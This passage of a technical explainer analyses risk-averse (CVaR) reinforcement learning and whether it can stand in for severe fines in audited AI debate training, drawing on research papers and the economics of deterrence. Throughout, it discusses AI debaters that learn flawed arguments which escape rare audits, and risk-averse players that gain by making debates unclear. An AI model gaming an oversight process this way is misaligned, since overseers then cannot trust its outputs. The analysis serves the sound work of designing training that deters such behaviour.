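| −12 | −2.8 |
| −3 | −1.0 |
| 0 | −0.4 |
| 2 (the quantile) | 0 |
| The other 95 | discarded |

The update depends on five episodes, and the fifth only sets the threshold. The update is the same whether a discarded episode returned 3 or 300. The worst episode supplies two thirds of the total weight. No weight is positive, so the update can only make sampled behaviour less likely. Good behaviour becomes more likely only because the probabilities have to add up to one.

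### What the estimator misses

Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed why this method often fails. The most obvious problem is that it discards most of the data, since α is typically between 0.01 and 0.05. They proved that sampling directly from the tail would cut the variance of the gradient to at most α times its usual value, or a twentieth at α = 0.05.

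The estimated quantile is also noisy. In a batch of 100 episodes, the number of returns below the true 5% quantile averages 5 with a standard deviation of 2.2, so the batch's "worst 5%" may really be the worst 3% or 7%. At α = 0.01, 37% of such batches contain no episode from the true tail. In the table above, replacing the return of −40 with an ordinary one would change the estimated CVaR from −10.6 to −2.

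Greenberg and colleagues call their third problem *blindness to success*. They demonstrated it in a maze where reaching the goal earns 16 points and each step loses 1, up to 32 in total. The short path crosses a zone that has a guard in 20% of episodes, and the guard takes a random amount, averaging 32 points. The short path has the best average return, while a longer path around the zone has the best CVaR at α = 0.05.

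With CVaR training, the learner never learned the long path. At times it took that path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of those episodes was among the worst 5%, so the optimizer never received them. In most updates, the worst episodes had reached neither the guard nor the goal. They all returned −32, so the quantile q̂ was also −32 and every weight Rᵢ − q̂ was zero.

A larger batch doesn't help. If a fraction β of episodes share the lowest return and β is larger than α, the chance of escaping this trap within n updates is at most

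n · exp(−2N(β − α)²)

With β = 0.25, α = 0.05 and batches of 400, the chance of escape within a million updates is below one in ten million. Larger batches lower this bound because they make it even more likely that the whole measured tail is flat. Starting from an ordinarily trained policy didn't help in the maze either, since that policy already preferred the short path.

Audited debates have a flat tail of this kind. If 10% of arguments are flawed and α is 0.05, the worst 26 of 512 debates consist of any that were fined, with the rest made up of honest ones that earned 0. The quantile is therefore 0, so honest arguments get no weight, and flawed arguments that escaped the audit are ignored because they scored above it. A batch without a fine produces no update, whereas ordinary training on the same batch would make flaws more likely. Ignoring successes is useful to the trainer here, because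 the ignored successes are flawed arguments that the audit missed.

### Starting with the average

To fix this blindness, Greenberg and colleagues started training at α = 1, where every episode counts, and gradually lowered α until it reached its target after 80% of the run. This schedule alone made the learner prefer the short path, because most of the training was close to ordinary training. They combined it with a sampler that learns which conditions lead to bad returns and makes them more common, and used importance weights to correct the averages. In the maze, the sampler would make the guard appear more often and impose a larger penalty.

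The combination learned the long path, but neither half did when tested alone. The sampler failed because it had the same blindness as the original method.

In a second test, a car had to follow an erratic driver closely for 30 seconds without a collision. The leading car chose a new action 20 times per episode, with a 0.2% chance of braking hard each time, so it braked hard in about 4% of episodes. At α = 0.01, standard CVaR training did worse than ordinary training even on CVaR. The combined method reduced the average penalty in the worst 1% of episodes by 28% compared with the two baselines, and it avoided the ordinary policy's rare accidents by keeping a longer distance.

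In the third test, the learner allocated servers to user requests, with occasional sudden peaks in demand. The learner with ordinary training kept 4 servers running and handled peaks poorly. The one trained with standard CVaR kept 8 running all the time. The one trained with the combined method kept 5 running and added more when a peak arrived, so it gave up less average return than the standard CVaR learner.

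The sampler needs control over the conditions. In audited debates it would save no audits, for the same reason as ordinary importance sampling.

### Risk over an episode and risk at each step

All of these objectives measure the return of a whole episode, and the risk of that return can differ greatly from the sum of the risks at each step. Suppose an episode has two steps, and each independently has a 5% chance of losing 10. At α = 0.05, the CVaR of each step is −10, which adds up to −20. But both losses happen together in only 0.25% of episodes, so the worst 5% of episodes average −10.5. Controlling risk step by step would make the learner much too cautious here. Similarly, a reward that always goes up by 10 and then down by 10 varies between steps but carries no risk over the episode. Because whole-episode CVaR doesn't split into separate steps, the usual methods for improving a policy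 one step at a time don't apply. The best action may also depend on the reward earned so far, since a learner that has already earned a lot can take a risk that would put one with less reward in the tail.

### Using every episode

Quantiles are easier to split into steps than CVaR. In *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, Luo and Delage (2026) use this to recover the discarded data. CVaR is the average of all quantiles from 0 to α, so they maximize a weighted sum of the usual CVaR objective and the average of those quantiles. The two terms are equal for any policy, so mixing them doesn't change the goal.

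The gain comes from how the quantile term is trained. A critic predicts a range of quantiles of the future return from each situation, and every step of every episode updates all of them. The policy then becomes more likely to take actions whose outcomes exceed the quantile it is tracking, so a good episode can reinforce the actions that led to it.

They tested this with 20 episodes per update and ten runs per method. In a maze similar to the one above, the short path crossed a square whose reward had an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 30. At α = 0.1, standard CVaR training would use only two of the 20 episodes in each update, and it failed to learn a reasonable policy. The new method quickly settled on the long, safe path. A competing method that caps returns at the best policy's quantile also earned high returns, but it didn't find the safe path in every run, even though they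 had given it the correct quantile.

In a moon-landing game, touching down on the right half of the ground added noise with average 0 and standard deviation 100. At α = 0.2, only the new method landed on the left almost every time. Similar noise in a pole-balancing task gave a similar result. Luo and Delage have not proved that the quantile updates converge from an arbitrary starting point, but a trainer can phase them out in favor of the standard method by the end of training.

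In all three tasks the noise was frequent. This critic predicts quantiles at evenly spaced levels, so a rare fine would be harder for it to handle. If 10% of arguments are flawed, fines fall on 0.1% of debates under the severe scheme. At the start of a debate, a critic with fewer than 500 levels would have no level low enough to reflect the fine.

### Extrapolating the tail

Another way to deal with scarce data is to estimate the extreme tail from losses that are merely large. According to *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that studies rare extremes, for a wide class of distributions the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold approximately follow a *generalized Pareto distribution*. This distribution has a scale parameter σ and a shape parameter ξ, and a larger ξ means a heavier tail.

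Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, built this into a policy gradient. The trainer picks a threshold u, fits σ and ξ to the losses above it, and estimates the average loss in the worst fraction α as

u + σ/(1 − ξ) · (1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ)

where s is the share of losses above u divided by α. For example, suppose 10% of losses exceed a threshold of 10, and the fit gives σ = 5 and ξ = 0.2. For α = 0.001, s is 100 and the estimate is about 63.5. In a batch of 1,000 episodes, only one loss belongs to the worst 0.1%, but the fit uses 100.

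The threshold has to be high enough that the losses above it follow the curve, but low enough to leave sufficient data for the fit. Davar and colleagues used a statistical test to choose among 20 candidate thresholds, and used the plain sample average if the curve didn't fit at any of them.

They first tried the method on artificial losses that followed the curve exactly, with 2,000 samples per update and α = 0.002, so the plain average used only four observations. The fitted version approached the best policy faster, and its advantage grew as the tail got heavier. They then used the method to decide how much of one kind of risk to hedge when selling a stock option, at α = 0.001. The fitted version made smaller errors than the plain average, especially with 1,000 simulated price paths instead of 10,000. Neither version reached the exact optimum, which they had determined from a million simulations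 per setting.

This policy had a single parameter. The method estimates the gradient by rerunning the simulation after changing each parameter separately, which is impractical for a neural network with many parameters. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, avoided this by differentiating the fitted formula directly. They trained a network with four hidden layers to hedge an option that pays off only after a large price rise, again at α = 0.001.

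| Hedging loss | Plain CVaR | Fitted tail |
|---|---|---|
| All price paths, average | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| All price paths, 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Extreme paths, average | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Extreme paths, 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Extreme paths, largest | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The extreme paths were the 0.1% with the highest option payoffs. The fitted version did better on them whether it was trained on 50,000 paths or 400,000. But its validation CVaR, which both versions were trained to minimize, ended up about the same as the plain CVaR version's. Fitting the tail mainly made early training faster and steadier on that measure, so the large gain on extreme paths does not show an equally large fall in overall tail risk.

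### Why a fixed fine has no tail to fit

Extrapolation assumes that the largest losses continue a smooth curve that begins with smaller ones. A fixed fine breaks this assumption. Under the severe scheme, a fined argument loses exactly 199 and an honest one loses 0, with nothing in between. For any threshold between the two, all the excesses are identical, so their variance is zero. In both hedging papers, the formula for the shape ξ divides by that variance, so ξ is undefined. Pérez Mendoza and Godin exclude this case by assumption.

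A threshold just below 0 would include the honest arguments, but the fitted curve would then predict losses of 50 or 120, which never happen. The statistical test should reject that fit, and the method would fall back to the plain sample average.

Extrapolation would also estimate the size of the largest losses, which the trainer already knows from having chosen the fine. The trainer would still not know how often flaws occur. The method makes more sense if the fine grows with the severity of the fault, as in Wang and colleagues' audit experiment, because the largest losses may then exceed any the trainer has sampled. The neural version also requires each loss to change smoothly with the policy's parameters, as a hedging loss does but an auditor's verdict on a written argument does not.

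### Training language models on the tail

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to text in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue film reviews in a positive tone and online comments without toxicity. They first trained on whole batches, then gradually dropped the highest-scoring texts until only the worst fraction α of each batch remained. They left PPO and KL regularization unchanged.

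The tail in their tests consisted of difficult prompts. For film reviews, these were the openings that a sentiment classifier had scored at −2.5 or lower. Higher scores are better in all three tasks:

| Training | Film reviews | Wikipedia comments | Toxic web prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.61 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | −1.16 | 1.69 | 2.56 |
| Risk-averse | −0.44 | 2.06 | 2.83 |

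The averages cover three runs. The two trained models' film-review scores had standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51 across runs, so that gain is less certain than its size suggests. A single run with GPT-J (6 billion parameters) improved from −1.51 to −1.11.

Training on the worst outcomes made the model slightly worse at predicting text. Its *perplexity*, which measures how improbable a fixed set of texts is under the model, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 on positive reviews. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6, but it also raised the average reward over all 5,000 test prompts from 1.57 to 1.76. Focusing on the tail evidently didn't lower the average reward here. One likely reason is that easy prompts leave little to improve, so dropping them concentrates training where it helps most. The gain in average reward would not carry over to a task in which safe behaviour earns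 less on average.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, looked at the trade-off more directly. They define the tail as the worst fraction of a model's answers to each prompt. They trained separate 70-million-parameter models at different values of α, then measured each one's CVaR at other levels. They also trained a single model that takes α as an input, so a user can choose the level after training. This model uses the Rockafellar–Uryasev form, with a small network that predicts the threshold y for each prompt and α.

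The table gives the average scores for the worst 20% and the worst 80% of answers. The harmlessness score has no fixed range, and the review score is the probability that a classifier assigns to positive sentiment.

| Model | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained at α = 0.5 | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
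| Trained at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| One model, adjustable α | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

For harmlessness, training on the worst tenth improved the tail score without lowering the broader score. For film reviews, it more than doubled the tail score but lowered the broader score from 0.89 to 0.79. The review scores had standard deviations of about 0.25 over five runs, so this drop could be due to chance. The adjustable model matched the best specialised model almost everywhere. In most of these comparisons, the model used for scoring during training also judged the results, but a separate language model gave a broadly similar ranking.

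Neither group trained below α = 0.1, so their tails contained at least a tenth of the answers. Fines that fall on one debate in a thousand are much rarer than that, and none of these tasks had a random audit.

### Making the tail predictable

Even after training lowers the tail, a developer doesn't know how bad the worst remaining failure is. A test may cover a million prompts while users send billions. A forecasting method that Jones and co-authors published in 2025 gives each test input a continuous risk score, such as the probability of a harmful answer. It plots the highest scores against the logarithm of how rarely inputs reach them, fits a straight line, and extends the line to rarer inputs. The method again relies on extreme value theory and has the same weakness, since the real tail may not follow the line.

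Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the forecast is often wrong. On toxic prompts from real users, it underestimated the highest probability of an answer beginning with an offensive word for all eleven language models they tested. They changed the model to fit the forecast's line rather than looking for a better curve. During training, they repeatedly split the inputs into a small test set and a large set representing deployment, and used the forecast's error as the loss. To stop the model from becoming predictable by becoming more dangerous, they allowed only changes that lowered an input's risk score.

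In one experiment, a language model played a game in which it must never reveal a password. The new method cut the squared forecast error on new inputs about 60-fold, while training that only minimized risk cut it less than 6-fold. Both methods reduced the worst-case risk by about the same amount, but the new one changed the model's first word on ordinary prompts over a hundred times less. In a grid with rare traps, the new method cut the error 14-fold and improved the agent's average return, though ordinary training to maximize the return cut the error by a similar factor. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the new method cut the error by a median factor of 3.3.

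Training has to include the rare kinds of input that cause the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no method can forecast the rare scores from common inputs alone.

Scores from a predictor of audit results would also avoid the problem with fixed fines, because the scores in the tail would vary even in a batch with no fines. However, the scores would not reflect any kind of flaw that the predictor misses.

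## Can risk aversion stand in for severe penalties when audits are rare?

The severe scheme needs a very large fine because an ordinary learner gives an outcome with a 1% chance only 1% of the weight. CVaR training gives bad outcomes more weight, so a much smaller fine might be enough.

### The fine needed to deter a flaw

A debater that always writes flawed arguments gets a reward of 1 from the judge and a penalty of F with probability p, so it averages 1 − pF. An honest debater gets 0. A risk-neutral learner therefore does better with honesty only if F is above 1/p, which is 100 when the trainer audits 1% of debates.

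For a learner trained on CVaR at a level α above p, the worst fraction α contains all the fined debates, and the remainder of it consists of debates that earned 1. The average over that fraction is

1 − pF/α

so the fine has to exceed only α/p, which is 5 at α = 0.05. If p is at least α, fines fill the whole worst fraction and any F above 1 is enough. In effect, CVaR training treats audits as 1/α times as frequent as they are, up to certainty. The table shows the smallest fine that makes constant flaws worse than constant honesty:

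| Objective | p = 0.01 | p = 0.02 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 100 | 50 | 20 | 2 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 20 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 5 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR, α = 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The severe scheme's fine is twice the minimum for an ordinary learner, so the corresponding fine for a CVaR learner at α = 0.05 is 10. Software that clips rewards to between −10 and 10 would leave this fine unchanged but would cut a fine of 200 to 10. If the software clips rewards to between −1 and 1, an ordinary learner needs audits of more than half of all debates, but the CVaR learner needs audits of only 2.5%, or α/2.

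However, these thresholds compare two finished policies, while a policy gradient moves in small steps from the current policy. If at least about 4% of arguments are honest, the 5% quantile is 0. Flaws that escape an audit then earn no credit, and any fine above 1 pushes the policy toward honesty. If more than about 96% of arguments are flawed, the quantile is 1. The cap on rewards then has no effect, so the gradient points the same way as in ordinary training, and the fine again has to exceed 100. With a fine of 10, a debater that starts with 10% of its arguments flawed would move toward honesty, but one that starts with 98% flawed would move toward 100%, even though complete honesty has a better CVaR.

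### Risk attitudes in the economics of deterrence

Becker compared the deterrent effects of a 1% rise in the probability of conviction, p, and a 1% rise in the fine, f. The first lowers the offender's expected utility by 1% of p[U(Y) − U(Y − f)], where U is utility and Y is the offender's income. The second lowers it by about 1% of p·f·U′(Y − f), where U′ is the value of one more dollar. The two effects are equal for a risk-neutral person. A risk-averse person values each dollar more after losing many, so raising the fine has the larger effect, while raising the probability of conviction has the larger effect on a risk-seeking person.

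Suppose someone has $100 and values money by its logarithm, which implies risk aversion. This person would pay $2.73 to avoid a 4% chance of a $50 fine, but only $2.02 to avoid a 50% chance of a $4 fine, although both cost $2 on average. A 4% chance of a $40 fine would deter them about as much as the 50% chance of a $4 fine. Risk aversion therefore lets the rare fine fall from $50 to $40, which is far less than the twentyfold reduction that CVaR appears to offer.

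CVaR also differs from this kind of risk aversion in how it responds to the certainty of punishment. While the audit rate p is below α, only the product pF matters, as it does for a risk-neutral offender. Once p reaches α, raising it does not further deter constant flaws.

Becker's argument for very rare, very large fines is even stronger for risk-averse offenders, because they commit fewer offences when the fine rises and the chance of being fined falls in proportion. Polinsky and Shavell's 2008 encyclopedia entry, *law, public enforcement of*, summarises their 1979 objection that some people will still commit the act and bear the risk of a huge fine. A society that counts their welfare should count that burden too, so the best fine may be well below the largest possible one. This objection concerns the welfare of offenders and doesn't imply that large fines fail to deter. A trainer who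 cares only about the finished policy has no such burden to count.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives a different reason for moderate penalties. It models people who may fake information on an application and who respond only to the probability of detection times the penalty. In this model, a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and little checking, while a planner who counts that harm prefers milder penalties and more checking.

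### No extra information about rare fines

If a debater writes 64 flawed arguments and the trainer audits each with 1% probability, there is a 53% chance that none is audited (0.99^64 ≈ 0.53). In that case, the estimated CVaR of the flawed arguments is 1 regardless of the size of the fine, which is better than the 0 for honest ones. If one argument is audited and the fine is 10, the estimate drops to about −2.1, while the true value is −1.

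More generally, if k of N flawed arguments incur a fine, and k/N is no more than α, the estimate is

1 − (k/N) · (F/α)

With F = 10 and α = 0.05, F/α is 200, which makes the formula the same as the one for the average reward under the severe scheme. The noise is therefore the same, and the trainer still needs about 1,600 flawed arguments for a clear estimate. Lowering α would allow a smaller fine, but at α = 0.01, the worst 1% of 64 episodes is less than one episode.

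Even with a smaller fine, the gradient still spikes. For a debater with 10% flaws, a fined argument has a reward of −9, which the CVaR estimator multiplies by 20 to give −180, close to the −199 of the severe scheme. Gradient clipping and Adam therefore still have to handle a spike of nearly the same size. Exponential utility has a similar effect. With k = 1, it needs a fine of only about 5.2, but it turns a fine of 6 into e⁵, or about 148, compared with 1 for an honest argument.

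CVaR has one advantage when gradients are clipped. Clipping can weaken the effect of a fine, but while the quantile is 0, batches without a fine produce no opposing gradient that could outweigh it.

Some programs predict the whole distribution of future rewards and could use it to avoid risky actions, but those predictions can be wrong. *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.92 between predicted and true risk in a control task where the actions had equal average rewards but known differences in risk. Choosing by predicted CVaR picked the safer action in at least 99% of the states that could be judged. In MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, the correlation was never stronger than 0.11, so a program that relied on those predictions would mostly avoid risks that weren't there.

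### How people learn about rare events

People have a related difficulty. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students choices between pairs of gambles. Half read the probabilities. The other half had to learn them by pressing two buttons, one for each gamble, that drew sample outcomes. They could press the buttons as often as they liked before making a choice that counted.

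In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of those who read the probabilities, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned from experience. The latter group behaved as if the rare loss were less likely than it was, while people who read the probabilities typically behave as if rare events were more likely than they are.

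Small samples explain at least part of this. The typical student drew 15 outcomes across both buttons, and 78% saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. When the rare outcome was the bad one, students who had seen it less often than expected chose the option containing it 92% of the time, compared with 50% for the other students.

Researchers disagree about whether sampling error fully explains why people underweight rare events when they learn from experience. Fox and Hadar attributed the effect to sampling error, as Barron and Ursino (2013) describe in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* notes that the effect is strongest when people have little experience but can persist when they have plenty, such as when they rely on a few recent cases. For example, a doctor who has seen thousands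 of patients may still underestimate the risk of a rare side effect.

Only the sampling part carries over directly to policy gradients. Among batches of 64 flawed arguments, 53% contain no fine, 34% contain one and 13% contain more, with an expected 0.64 fines per batch. The estimator is unbiased, so it doesn't underweight fines in the long run. But in the 53% of batches without a fine, loss aversion can't make up for its absence.

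### When honest debaters also lose

The running example makes the trade look better than it is, because honest arguments always earn 0 and unpunished flaws always earn 1. Suppose instead that a win earns 1 and a loss earns 0, and that honest arguments win 60% of debates while flawed ones win 90%. A flaw then adds 0.3 to the average reward, so at an audit rate of 1%, the fine must exceed 30 to deter an ordinary learner.

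Without fines, the worst 5% of debates are all losses for either kind of argument, so both have a CVaR of 0 at α = 0.05. The learner ignores the gain from the flaw, and any fine at all makes flaws worse than honesty. But it also ignores the gain from arguing well. An honest debater that raised its win rate from 60% to 90% would still have a CVaR of 0. The table shows how both effects depend on α:

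| α | Fine needed to deter constant flaws | Honest win rate above which further wins count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Any | 95% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 30 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 30 | 50% |
| 1 (average) | 30 | 0% |

To reward an honest debater for improving on a 60% win rate, the trainer has to set α to at least 0.4. The fine must then be as large as for an ordinary learner, because above that level 1/α multiplies the gain from a flaw and the fine equally. A lower α allows smaller fines only because the objective ignores many wins.

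A debater that writes nothing and always loses also has a CVaR of 0. If auditors occasionally fine sound arguments by mistake, writing nothing becomes strictly better than arguing honestly at α = 0.05. Polinsky and Shavell describe the same problem in law, where mistaken convictions discourage people from useful activities. They note that risk-averse people benefit when only those at fault pay, since careful behaviour then removes the risk. But a debater that cannot tell its false claims from its true ones can lower its risk only by making fewer claims.

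The trainer could apply CVaR to the fine alone and keep the ordinary average for the judge's reward, so the learner would still gain from winning. But as long as fines fall on fewer than 5% of debates, this just multiplies the fine by 20, which turns a fine of 10 back into a fine of 200.

### What normalization removes

The Rockafellar–Uryasev form of CVaR is the ordinary average of a transformed reward, with the quantile as the threshold y:

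u = y − (1/α) · (y − R)₊

*Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) introduces non-linear GRPO, a variant of GRPO that can also optimize CVaR. Standard GRPO would divide u by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the factor 1/α.

With the threshold at 0 and a fine of 10, a fined argument in the running example has a u of −180 and every other argument has a u of 0. In a group of 16 with one fine, normalization turns these into the usual −3.87 and +0.26, and the result would be the same with a fine of 2 or with α at 0.5. The updates still go in the right direction, because groups without a fine have no effect, whereas ordinary GRPO reinforces flaws in them. This improvement comes from the cap at y, not from the 1/α.

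For a debater that almost always writes flawed arguments, the threshold is 1 and no reward is above it, so u is just the original reward multiplied by 20 and shifted. Normalization removes both changes, so the learner receives the same advantages as in ordinary GRPO with a fine of 10. That fine is too small, because an ordinary learner needs one of more than 100 even without normalization. Leaving out the division in the normalization step would keep the factor of 20, along with its noise.

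### A debate that is no longer zero-sum

Debate is usually a *zero-sum* game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. When the players divide the judge's votes, as in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, their average rewards always add up to 1, so no change in behaviour can raise both.

The two players' CVaRs don't have a fixed sum. If two evenly matched players each win half of their debates outright, both have a CVaR of 0 at α = 0.05, but this rises to 0.5 if every debate ends with the votes split evenly. Risk-averse players would therefore both do better in debates so unclear that the judge always splits its votes. Ordinary players would average 0.5 in either case, so training would give them no reason to make debates unclear.

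Risk aversion also weakens the opponent's incentive to expose flaws. If the opponent learned to win 40% of debates against flawed arguments instead of 10%, its CVaR would still be 0. Transferring the debater's penalty to the opponent as a reward would keep the game zero-sum in ordinary rewards, but it wouldn't motivate a risk-averse opponent, because a transfer in 1% of debates doesn't affect its worst 5%. The trainer could preserve the opponent's incentive by making only the debater risk-averse and training the opponent on its average reward, but the two players' objectives still wouldn't sum to a constant.

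### Evidence from audited training

No published experiment appears to have tested whether risk aversion can replace a severe fine in audited training. Liu and colleagues trained language models of up to 8 billion parameters on CVaR, which shows that risk-averse training is feasible at that size, but they used no random audits or fines. Wang and colleagues used both, but trained on average reward.

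Wang and colleagues got better results from frequent audits, even though their training objective was risk-neutral by design. By Becker's reasoning, those results might suggest a risk-seeking learner, which a trainer could try to correct with risk aversion. But Mungan and Klick (2014), in *Forfeiture of Illegal Gains, Attempts, and Implied Risk Preferences*, show that offenders can respond more to the probability of being caught than to the size of the fine without having a taste for risk, if those who are caught also lose what they gained. A 1% rise in the probability of being caught, p, then raises a risk-neutral offender's expected loss by 1% of p(Y + f), where Y is the gain and f is the fine, while a 1% rise in the fine raises it by only 1% of pf. The audits in the experiment worked similarly, since they replaced the proxy's score with the gold reward before subtracting any fine. Together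 with sampling noise, this could explain the advantage of frequent audits without any preference for risk.
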